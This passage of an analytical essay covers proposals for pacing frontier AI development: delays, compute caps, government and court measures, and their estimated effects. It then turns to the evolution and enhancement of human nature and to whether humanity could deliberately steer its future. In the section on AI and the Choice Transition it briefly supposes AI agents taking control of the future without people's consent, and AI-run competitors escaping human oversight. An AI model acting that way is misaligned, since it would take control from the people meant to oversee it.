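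The effect could be larger if the rival depends on copying the leader or, as Amodei hopes, decides to pause as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies adopt each other's safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He argues that it could also set an example from second place.

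On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI echoed his call for guardrails.

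The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. When training starts in January, it can use whatever the researchers have learned since November. What the company mainly loses is six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would make research s times as fast as the current one does, 42 days without it delay later progress by

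42 × (1 − 1/s) days.

The formula gives a delay of 2.4 days for an AI model that makes research 6% faster, which is close to the project's estimate, and 21 days for one that doubles the speed of research. It is only a rough illustration of the project's much more detailed model, but it suggests that the same pause would have a larger effect once AI does more of the research. Lifland thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the delay.

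Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI, and Amodei wants a law that makes all frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days. Because these waits recur with every new model, their estimated effects are larger than those of a single wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) bases its estimate of the delay to superintelligence on the AI Futures Project's model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

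| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
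| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year to an intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

The estimates all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The 60- to 90-day figure also generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Still, it is hard to dispute the main reason the delays are short, which is that researchers keep using the previous model during a wait, and that model is only slightly worse.

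Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, has compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he writes that Amodei's offer amounts to slowing to 85. This is a fair criticism of the offer's effect on pace, but Anthropic also wanted to protect its weights from theft and improve its model's alignment. Six weeks could be enough for useful work on both, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later.

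### What companies could agree to limit

Companies that slow down together don't lose ground to each other, but they have to agree on something that outsiders can measure. Larsen and Dean suggest that auditors check how each company divides its computing power. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favours combining a cap on computing power for AI R&D, which works immediately, with a waiting period before deployment, whose benefits last longer. The think tank IFP prefers that companies move resources away from automated AI research only if that research passes a threshold for severe risk, which would avoid giving up cures and economic growth unnecessarily.

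Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to push it below a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea but points out that companies could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but still predict ordinary text badly enough to stay within the limit.

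Even an agreement among all American companies would leave out China. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a purely American pause could delay the frontier by about a year at most. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years and therefore wants an international agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would stop dangerous advances while keeping current, safe AI in use. Aguirre says such limits would be easier to enforce than limits on most software, because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips that AI needs.

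### What governments and courts can bind

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments cover risk management and do not limit the pace of development. They apply only to the companies that signed, which can withdraw. The audits could still provide the information that a later limit on pace would need.

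The US government has more influence over releases. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The government can therefore stop a company from selling a model, but the company can still use it to develop the next one. Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training and use as well, under a well-defined procedure without secret decisions. That safeguard matters because the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to a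 November report in The Information.

European law also mainly affects models on the market. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) explains that since August the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's sale and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A company that keeps its best model for internal research has less to lose from either measure.

American chip export rules can slow rivals but not the leading American companies. Since 19 November, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between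 its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this remote access completely. The rules could lengthen the American lead and so make a longer American pause possible, but nothing obliges anyone to pause.

Talks between the United States and China have so far produced no limit on the pace of AI development. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. The two countries have also set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The channel could help them avoid misunderstandings and perhaps build some of the trust they would need to agree on pace.

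A court order could be stricter than any of these measures. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. If the nonprofits won, the order would cover research inside the companies, which most current rules do not reach. But it would bind only the companies they sued, so a Chinese developer could carry on.

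### A limit that did not stop the rise

A binding limit on each person can also fail to stop the total from rising. On 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before journals publish them, limited each person to two submissions a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv said it was imposing the limit in response to AI and that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported 42,152 submissions in October, a record at the time.

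The 4.4% rise was larger than the average of about 3% a month implied by a doubling in two years. One month of data is too little to show that the limit had no effect, and submissions might have risen even more without it. But the limit applied to each person rather than to the total, so anyone who had been submitting one paper a month could still submit a second, and new people could join.

Larsen and Dean's cap on computing power has a similar weakness, because it limits the share a company can use for capabilities research rather than the amount. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for this research. Cutting the share to 15% reduces the amount by about three-quarters. But if the company's total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the amount used for research will return to its original level in about 19 months. A fixed limit on the amount would not loosen in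 this way, but new companies could still add to the world's total.

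## Whether people can control changes to human nature

Any limit on technology depends on people continuing to want roughly what they wanted when they set it. If technology changes human abilities and desires, people may no longer want the limit. Such changes could come from unplanned selection, individuals enhancing themselves, or one generation designing the next.

The methods available in 2026 are modest compared with those philosophers discuss. In embryo selection, a fertility clinic tests the genes of several embryos and the parents choose which one to implant. This lets them avoid some serious inherited diseases and slightly shift the odds for traits that depend on many genes, but they can only choose among combinations of genes they already carry. Brain–computer interfaces, which pick up signals from nerve cells, have let some paralysed people control a computer or produce speech.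 Neither method lets anyone decide in detail what another person will want.

### Evolution without a plan

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, gives two reasons to doubt what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has already produced minds, language and culture. First, past progress may have been luck. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, everyone able to think about the question would live on one of the others, so our own successful history is poor evidence that success was likely. Second, even if progress was nearly inevitable until now, the conditions behind it may not last.

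One of these conditions is that people's desires don't match what would spread their genes. Anyone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm or egg banks at every opportunity, and very few people do. If modern conditions lasted long enough, evolution would probably remove this mismatch by favouring people who want descendants for their own sake or who dislike contraception. Culture could remove it sooner. Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control and whose women had nine children on average.

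The other condition is slow reproduction. A couple can have about one child a year, and each child takes about fifteen years to mature. The world economy has long grown faster than the population, which is why average incomes have risen.

Uploaded minds would remove this protection. Uploading means scanning a brain in such detail that a computer can run a working model of it. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would already be an adult with all the original's skills. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less. If the population doubles every a weeks and the economy every b weeks, then after t weeks average income has changed by a factor of

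2<sup>t/b − t/a</sup>,

so it falls whenever the population doubles faster than the economy. Suppose that 1,000 uploads double in number every week, while the economy supporting them doubles every year, many times faster than the world economy grows now.

| Week | Uploads | Size of economy | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 105 | 6.6 |
| 10 | About 1 million | 114 | 0.11 |
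| 23 | About 8 billion | 136 | 0.00002 |

Uploads would also work, so the economy might grow much faster. But uploads need chips, electricity and raw materials, and no supply of these could double every week for long. Even if uploads spread into space in all directions at the speed of light, the volume they occupied would grow only eightfold during the second year, while their number, if it kept doubling every week, would grow by a factor of 4.5 quadrillion. In practice, copying would slow once average income had fallen close to the cost of running a copy. A welfare programme that guaranteed every upload an income while allowing unlimited copying would soon go bankrupt.

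### Two ways to lose what people value

Bostrom describes two scenarios in which minds under this kind of pressure evolve towards something terrible. In the first, uploads save effort by buying services from specialised programs. They start with arithmetic, then buy help with putting thoughts into words, and finally pay a program to make decisions about their lives. Those who prefer to think for themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, enjoy it but are less efficient and gradually lose out. The end result may be a rich and complex economy in which nobody is conscious.

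In the second scenario, minds stay conscious but have no time for anything except work. People enjoy humour, love, games and art because these tendencies helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, or at least did not hinder them. If the most successful future minds are those that do repetitive work without a break, these activities could become rare or disappear.

Bostrom doubts that play and art would survive as a way of showing off, like a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow. Uploads would not need to attract mates, and they could prove their abilities more efficiently by letting an auditor inspect them, much as lenders now rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches. Some forms of showing off are also worthless in themselves, such as destroying property to gain prestige.

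Neither scenario is a forecast. The first requires that collections of separate programs work better than whole minds, and Bostrom admits that human-like minds might remain the most efficient arrangement if a mathematical module has to fit closely with a particular language module. There is also no established theory of which kinds of computation are conscious, so it is hard to say whether outsourcing would remove consciousness or just move it elsewhere.

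### Why one country could not prevent this

A law against creating the wrong kinds of minds would probably fail, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. Bostrom instead proposes changing which minds succeed, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep the activities people value.

A single country that did this would fall behind its rivals. Suppose two powers start with equal wealth, and one grows at 30% a year while the other grows at 27% because it protects leisure and art. After 50 years the slower one has 24% of their combined wealth, and after 100 years 9%. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run, because it would have no outside competitors.

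This conclusion assumes that evolution would take one of the terrible courses by default, and Bostrom sees no strong reason to believe or reject this. Even if only a singleton could prevent disaster, he leaves open what people should do now, because a singleton might become a permanent, global oppressive regime.

The slower power in the example suffers only a relative loss, unless its rival seizes its property or takes resources it needs. Bostrom thinks a shrinking share would still be a disaster, because minds that value nothing would use resources that others could have used to live good lives. Someone who mainly wants human life to continue somewhere could settle for something much less than a singleton, such as strong defences and secure property rights.

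### Humans and AI as one evolutionary unit

Selection could also change people by joining them to their machines. Earlier in evolution, parts that had reproduced separately began to reproduce together when genes joined into chromosomes, and again when two kinds of microbe merged into the complex cell from which all plants and animals descend. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, proposes that the same could happen to humans and AI.

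Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, thinks a simple law would be enough to let natural selection act on a human and an AI device as a single unit. The law would require everyone to carry an AI device, and parents to copy the contents of their devices onto their children's. Children would then inherit the contents of their parents' devices as well as their genes, so pairs of humans and devices would meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. As selection acted on these pairs, humans and devices would come to depend more on each other.

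An experiment with bacteria shows how an outside rule can do this. Researchers in Rainey's field grew communities of a red strain and a green strain in 60 small wells. Every two days they discarded half of the communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities with the most even mix, both strains survived. At least at first, the researchers' rule maintained the mix, because the bacteria had no tendency to do so themselves.

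Rainey adds in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) that the partner that started such a union need not end up in control of it. Mitochondria, which supply energy to our cells, descend from free-living bacteria that lost most of their genes, and humans could end up in a similar position. Michael Hochberg, who has worked with Rainey on the idea, is less worried. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), he points out that many great transitions involved a loss of autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of life. However, the parts still lost their autonomy, and evolutionary success does not show that the result is good for anyone. The partners also might not think as one, a question that Shi treats separately in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (2026).

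The main difficulty for Rainey's proposal is that AI systems become outdated within a year or two, long before a human generation has passed. If companies kept updating everyone's device, they would also erase the inherited differences that selection needs. Rainey's 2026 paper describes a faster route through businesses. A company could store its routines and training methods in an AI system, copy the system to new places and recruit new staff there. Competition would then favour the systems that produced the most successful copies, and these might select employees who do what the AI tells them. This would change how people behave at work long before it changed their genes.

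### Whether enhancement stays voluntary

People who enhance themselves at least decide to do so, but that decision may be less free if their rivals are doing the same. Suppose two equally good employees want a promotion worth 10 to each of them. A drug would improve either one's performance, but its side effects would reduce the taker's gain by 3. If only one takes the drug, that person gets the promotion. If both or neither take it, each has an even chance. The first employee's expected gains are as follows.

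| | Second employee declines | Second employee takes the drug |
|---|---|---|
| First employee declines | 5 | 0 |
| First employee takes the drug | 7 | 2 |

Each employee does better by taking the drug, whatever the other does. Both therefore take it and expect to gain 2, although each would have expected 5 if neither had taken it. Nobody forces them, but refusing now means losing the promotion. If their jobs were at stake instead, the legal right to refuse would be worth little.

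The result is worse for both because the drug only helps one person get ahead of another. Some critics of genetic enhancement think intelligence is like this, so nobody would gain if everybody became cleverer. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, reply that cleverer people could also find cures and solve environmental problems, which benefits everyone. If the drug also made each taker's work more valuable by 4, both employees would end up with 6, more than the 5 they started with. The pressure to take it would be even stronger, but they would have much less reason to resent it.

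The blog essay *Technology will destroy human nature* predicts that this pressure will go much further. Its main analogy is a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman gave strands of viral RNA everything they needed to copy themselves and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The strands no longer had to infect anything, so those that copied fastest took over, and after 74 generations their length had fallen from 4,500 units to 220. The essay argues that people will likewise shed whatever technology makes unnecessary, because those who refuse will lose out to those who don't.

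The analogy shows how quickly selection can strip away unused abilities, but people, unlike the molecules in Spiegelman's experiment, have laws, trade unions and friends, and they can change the rewards for enhancement. Sports federations, for instance, ban drugs and test athletes because most competitors would prefer a contest in which nobody takes drugs. Such a ban requires a single body that can exclude cheats and tests that can detect them. Federations can exclude cheats and often detect them, but companies and armies in different countries would have no such body or tests. Competition between them could therefore make enhancement close to compulsory, even if every country guaranteed the right to refuse.

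### Lewis on the power to make people

C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that "man's power over nature" is really some people's power over others. His examples are the aeroplane, the radio and contraception. An aeroplane passenger can fly only while other people allow it, and could also be bombed from the air. Contraception lets living people decide who will exist in future generations and, if they use it for selective breeding, what those people will be like.

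Lewis argues that each generation shapes the next but can reject some of what it inherited. If one generation learned to make its descendants exactly as it pleased, everyone born later would be weaker, however good their machines, because their ancestors would already have decided how they would use those machines. Within that generation, a small group would hold the power, so the final conquest of nature would mean "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions."

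Lewis calls these few the Conditioners. Earlier teachers also tried to shape children, but with little success. John Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no taste for poetry, but mothers and children ignored such advice. More importantly, the teachers were subject to the same moral standards they taught. Lewis calls these standards the Tao and thinks they are objective and common to the great traditions. The Conditioners would be able to manufacture a sense of duty, so they could not appeal to duty to decide which kind to manufacture. They would have only their impulses to guide them, and these come from heredity, digestion and the weather, so humanity would fall back under nature's control just as it completed its conquest of nature.

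The first half of this argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether morality is objective. Parents who edit an embryo's genes have a power that the child lacks either way. But to conclude that the designers would rule their descendants permanently, Lewis assumes that they have complete control and use it to fix their descendants' aims. A generation could instead give its children better memories and the means to redesign themselves, which would make the children more powerful than their parents.

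The second half relies on the mistaken assumption that people who can explain a value no longer have reason to follow it. A doctor who knows exactly how hormones make parents love their babies usually still loves her own, and may be glad of the hormones. Jordan (2008), in *The Invention of Man*, also objects that Lewis offers no evidence for the Tao, and that people might use the new technology to become more benevolent, and so more human by Lewis's own standard. However, Jordan deliberately leaves aside the danger of a small elite with power over everyone else, except to hope that self-knowledge will weaken the desire to dominate. That hope offers little protection if the elite can choose everyone else's desires.

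### Habermas on designed children

In *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, part of his book *The Future of Human Nature*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas raises an objection that applies even without an elite, when ordinary parents choose their children's traits from a market. Supporters compare this to choosing a school or a tutor. Habermas replies that a child can challenge an upbringing. A daughter whose parents push her towards music can argue, refuse to practise, or later reject their ambitions for her. If they chose her genes for the same purpose, she had no chance to argue, because they made the decision before she existed.

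Habermas thinks that parents who genetically engineer their daughter to be musical could harm her in two ways. She may find it harder to see herself as the sole author of her life, because someone else designed a part of her that should have developed naturally. She and her parents would also no longer be equals, because she could never do the same to them. Habermas allows treatment that prevents serious disease because doctors can reasonably assume that the future person would agree to it, but he thinks they can't assume this about being made musical.

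According to Metapsychology's review of Habermas's *The Future of Human Nature*, genes are one of many influences on development, not a program, so parents cannot determine their child's life in advance. This weakens the case for the word "programming", which Habermas uses throughout the book, but he anticipated part of the objection. He thinks a child could be harmed by knowing that somebody designed her, however little the design achieved. The harm would then depend on how people react to that knowledge, and Habermas himself asks why they should not get used to it and shrug.

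The contrast with upbringing is also less sharp than Habermas suggests, because people cannot contest the choice of their first language or undo their first three years of childhood either. The relevant questions seem to be how narrow the parents' aim was and how much it limits the child. Better general health or memory would be useful in almost any life the child might choose, whereas a body suited only to gymnastics would not. Habermas accepts some general improvements, such as a stronger immune system, as consistent with healing, and it is hard to see why a better memory should be treated differently.

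### The reversal test

Some opposition to enhancement may come only from a preference for the status quo. Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. In the reliable group, 60.2% preferred their present combination of price and reliability, and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the less reliable group, 58.3% preferred what they had, and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service at a higher price.

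Their reversal test is a way to detect this bias. Someone who thinks that raising a trait, such as intelligence, would have bad consequences overall should also consider lowering it. If that seems bad too, they should explain why the present level is the best one, since most possible levels are not. They might argue that evolution has already found the best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. They might also argue that the cost of changing the trait would outweigh the benefits, as it would if everybody were made four inches taller, or that the risks are too great.

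Bostrom and Ord add a second test to deal with such answers. In it, a poison in the water supply is about to cause everyone mild brain damage, and a safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to cancel it out. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later, the poison disappears and everyone starts to become cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would put the poison back. If the extra intelligence is welcome then, it is hard to explain why the therapy would have been bad without the poison.

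Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a strong reply to the claim that greater intelligence would have bad consequences, but a weaker reply to Lewis and Habermas. Bostrom and Ord suggest that anyone who thinks parents should not have more control over their children's traits should ask whether parents ought to have less. They note that the philosopher Michael Sandel, who values being "open to the unbidden", seems to think so and may therefore pass the test. But there is good reason to expect the best amount of control to lie in the middle, because parents need some influence to raise a child, while complete influence would leave the child no life of her own. This explains why a large change in either direction could be harmful, though it doesn't show that today's level is exactly right. Habermas also objects to a kind of control that the child cannot answer, which a test that compares amounts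 of control does not measure. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their method cannot fully address moral objections that are not about consequences.

### A pill that makes its taker glad

They also imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or science. We are glad to have these, but we are judging the change with minds that it produced. As Jordan argues more generally, people judge their motives by other motives they already have, so someone who could alter all their motives would have no independent standard left.

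A simple case is a pill that changes what its taker cares about and also guarantees that they will be glad to have taken it. A man takes it, loses interest in his friends, and reports that he has never regretted it. Normally such a report would be evidence that the change was good for him. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio

P(glad | the change was good) / P(glad | the change was bad).

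If a medical treatment leaves 90% of the people it helps glad, but only 20% of those it harms, the ratio of the two probabilities is 4.5. Someone who had thought the treatment equally likely to help or harm a patient should be 82% confident that it helped a patient who is glad. With the pill, both probabilities are 100%, so the ratio is 1 and his gladness is no evidence of whether it helped him.

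By the three-part test, the man had partial control over the change the pill made. The outcome depended on his choice. It matched his intention if he wanted to care less about his friends and understood what would happen. If he hoped to become a better person, his later satisfaction cannot show that he succeeded. He has lost the third part of control, the ability to correct the outcome, because he will never want to take an antidote even if one exists.

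Growing up also changes people's values, and most adults are glad it happened. But growing up does not guarantee their approval, as some changes to human nature could. Some adults regret their education or leave the religion they grew up in, so the approval of the others is some evidence that the change was good. A change to human nature is therefore easier to trust if it leaves people able to regret it.

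Another safeguard is to let someone the pill has not affected make the decision. Bostrom suggests that a person could appoint trusted overseers with the power to reverse a change that the person would not have approved of beforehand. An upload could appoint an unaltered copy of itself. This makes it possible to undo a change, but the change is judged by the person's old values, and a ten-year-old with the same power over their older self might well reverse adolescence.

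Overseers can also miss slow changes if they compare each version of a person only with the one before. Suppose someone makes a small adjustment every year that reduces how much they care about friendship by 5%. Every version finds the next one acceptable, but after 14 years they care less than half as much as they did at the start. Comparing each version with the first would reveal the change, although this comparison becomes less useful as the person's circumstances change and the first version's views go out of date.

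Jordan's own solution is better knowledge. Someone deciding whether to stop liking chocolate could find out why they like it, what part it has played in their life and what would change without it. This would prevent many mistakes, but people would still need existing values to decide whether they want those effects. Lewis would say they need objective values. Even if these exist, people have to recognise them, and a pill could impair that ability while leaving the person who took it certain that their judgement had improved.

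Friends and doctors can judge a change to one person from outside, but nobody can do this if a whole generation changes at once. Societies could keep an outside view by introducing changes slowly and making sure that a large group remains unaltered and has enough power to object. But if the changes give people an economic or military advantage, that group will lose influence when its judgment is most needed.

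## Whether humanity as a whole could steer its future

A country that limits technology on its own risks falling behind its rivals, but countries acting together could limit the competition. They would be steering, which means influencing large-scale outcomes deliberately, and with enough foresight that the intended results tend to follow. Nobody has yet done this for humanity as a whole over the long term.

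### Forces without foresight

In *The Choice Transition*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas describe history as a succession of forces. Ten billion years ago, physics would have explained most of what happened, such as galaxies forming. Ten million years ago, the best explanation would have been biological evolution, and ten thousand years ago, the spread of ideas and customs. Each force gave rise to the next without foresight. Even culture developed largely without understanding at first, as when people made cheese long before they knew about bacteria.

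In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition brings it about and almost nobody would have chosen it. Assadi argues that farming spread in a similar way. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were worse fed and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably have refused the change if given the choice.

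People today plan well on a small or medium scale, as when they construct a building or run a vaccination campaign. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas name three barriers to doing the same for the long-run future. People don't understand well how their actions affect it, many of them care more about the short term, and they often fail to work together even when they share a goal. These barriers are matters of degree. Campaigners worked to abolish slavery, and the framers of the US constitution still influence American politics, but such efforts also had important consequences that nobody expected.

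The rest of the future comes from natural limits, old choices that are hard to change (such as legal systems), and forces that nobody chose. For example, many people like to eat meat, and markets turned their separate preferences into factory farming, which many people find repugnant.

### The Choice Transition

The Choice Transition is a proposed shift after which deliberate steering decides which major forces shape history. New forces could still appear, but whoever was steering would understand and accept them before they became powerful. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas expect the transition to happen if an agent or coalition with enough power

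- is farsighted enough to understand and shape new forces,
- cares significantly about the long term, and
- can coordinate to carry out what it thinks would be good.

They think the world falls far short on all three today, but that some agent or coalition will very likely meet them eventually.

These conditions cover only two parts of the test of control. Power and coordination make the outcome depend on what the coalition chooses, and foresight helps the outcome match its intentions. But a coalition that met all three conditions could still do something that nobody, including its own members, could undo.

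Cotton-Barratt and Douglas also think that steering, once dominant, could stay so permanently. One reader's comment on the essay objects that most earlier forces were forms of Darwinian competition, so permanent steering would have to control competition of every kind forever, even among the ideas of those who steer. A simple calculation shows how demanding this is. If steering breaks down with probability q in each century, the chance that it lasts n centuries is

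(1 − q)<sup>n</sup>.

If humanity's collective control has a 1% chance of failing each century, it has an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to be about 0.007% per century. A farsighted coalition might lower the risk over time, but no human institution has been anywhere near that reliable. The argument for a Choice Transition therefore gives more reason to expect that one will begin than that it will last.

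### How AI could help, hasten or prevent it

AI could improve foresight by helping people work out where their plans would lead. It could also improve coordination, because AI assistants could negotiate far more agreements than people and organisations have time to reach themselves, and bring them to people for approval. Rivals could also give their secrets to AI negotiators created for a single negotiation and delete the negotiators afterwards, so that neither side learned the other's secrets.

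AI could change who steers the future. AI agents might steer it themselves, with or without people's consent, or they might share control with people, as in a government where AI systems make the plans and officials make some of the judgements. Automation could also concentrate power, because leaders would depend less on workers and on deputies they cannot fully trust. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas note that concentrated power would make coordination easier. It could therefore bring about a Choice Transition in which most of humanity has no say.

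Competition between AI systems could instead prevent the transition. A company today can pursue aims besides profit, partly because its rivals cannot expand instantly and their owners and employees have consciences. Rivals run by AI might not be limited in either way, and in that case anyone who spent resources on something other than growth would soon lose influence. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas doubt that this would block the transition forever, since the AI systems would probably be working for people who could still make agreements. Their argument depends on people keeping meaningful oversight of those systems.

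Automated research could quickly take the world from a state in which nobody can steer humanity's future to one in which somebody steers it very effectively. Whoever first gained that ability could make lasting decisions while everybody else was still trying to understand the latest inventions.

### Singletons, lock-in and the long reflection

Philosophers have proposed several ideas that are easy to confuse with the Choice Transition. One is the singleton, or single highest power, which Bostrom distinguishes from a world government in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A moral code could be a singleton if everybody followed it, it included a rule to favour others who followed it, and it was detailed enough to coordinate the whole world. Another is value lock-in, discussed by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which the values governing the future become fixed for an extremely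 long time.

The long reflection is an idea from William MacAskill and Toby Ord. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces the Global Priorities Institute's definition of it as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which humanity works out what is ultimately of value. People would do this before making irreversible decisions, such as whether to spread to the stars.

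| | Choice Transition without it | It without a Choice Transition |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | Rival blocs foresee disruptive technologies and agree on how to handle them, but no authority stands above the blocs | A world dictator collects taxes and crushes revolts, but never plans beyond the next decade |
| Value lock-in | A coalition steers the world, reviews its aims every generation and sometimes changes them | Competition produces minds that only want to multiply, and technology then stops changing |
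| Long reflection | A ruler with fixed beliefs starts settling other galaxies immediately | No clear case, since without steering, competition would make the irreversible decisions while people were still debating |

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas say that value lock-in essentially requires a Choice Transition, but the example in the table suggests otherwise. That example combines two mechanisms that Assadi describes. Competition can change what minds value, and if technology later stagnates, whatever is most competitive can remain so indefinitely. Nobody would have to choose or enforce these values. The Choice Transition is also not clearly distinct from a singleton, because blocs that coordinated well enough would count as a single agency under Bostrom's broad definition.

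### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge influences history and people cannot predict that growth by rational methods. Mises Wire explains that knowledge is unpredictable in this way because anyone who could predict a future piece of knowledge would already have it. *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the example of someone in 1957 with a clear idea of the internet and how it would work.

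This argument is convincing about the content of discoveries, but people can often predict roughly what a discovery will do without knowing how it will work. An engineer can expect batteries to become cheaper without knowing which new material will lower the cost. Such predictions fail when a discovery makes something entirely new possible. Nobody in 1900 could have planned for nuclear weapons, which dominated relations between the great powers within half a century.

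Popper's argument therefore counts strongly against any fixed plan for the next few centuries, but less against steering that people correct as they learn more. Popper favoured small reforms whose results people could check. Automated research would make this kind of steering harder by leaving less time to check each discovery. People could hold back a discovery until they understood it, but only if everyone able to use it agreed to wait.

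### Knowledge that is spread among millions

Friedrich Hayek held that social order needs no designer. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) focused on knowledge that people already have, arguing that facts about particular times and places are scattered among millions of people. Official statistics lose much of this knowledge because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who could get the information he also needed about the wider economy from prices. Hayek saw the dispute as being about whether one authority or many separate people should do the planning.

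Hayward argues in *Hayek's Central Thesis at 80* that no amount of data or computing power can give a central planner this local knowledge. It is hard to know in advance whether that is true, since AI systems could observe far more of what happens in each shop and factory than statisticians ever have. But if AI systems also made the local decisions, they would produce new local knowledge faster, and the planner's task would grow along with the planner's abilities.

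A better reply is that steering does not require central planning. When governments limited CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, they did not need to know how each refrigerator factory should replace them. They left manufacturers to find alternatives. Hayek's argument therefore implies a limit on how detailed steering can be. A simple rule needs much less local knowledge than a plan does, though it can still fail if millions of people respond to it in unexpected ways.

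### Hanson's doubts about choosing together

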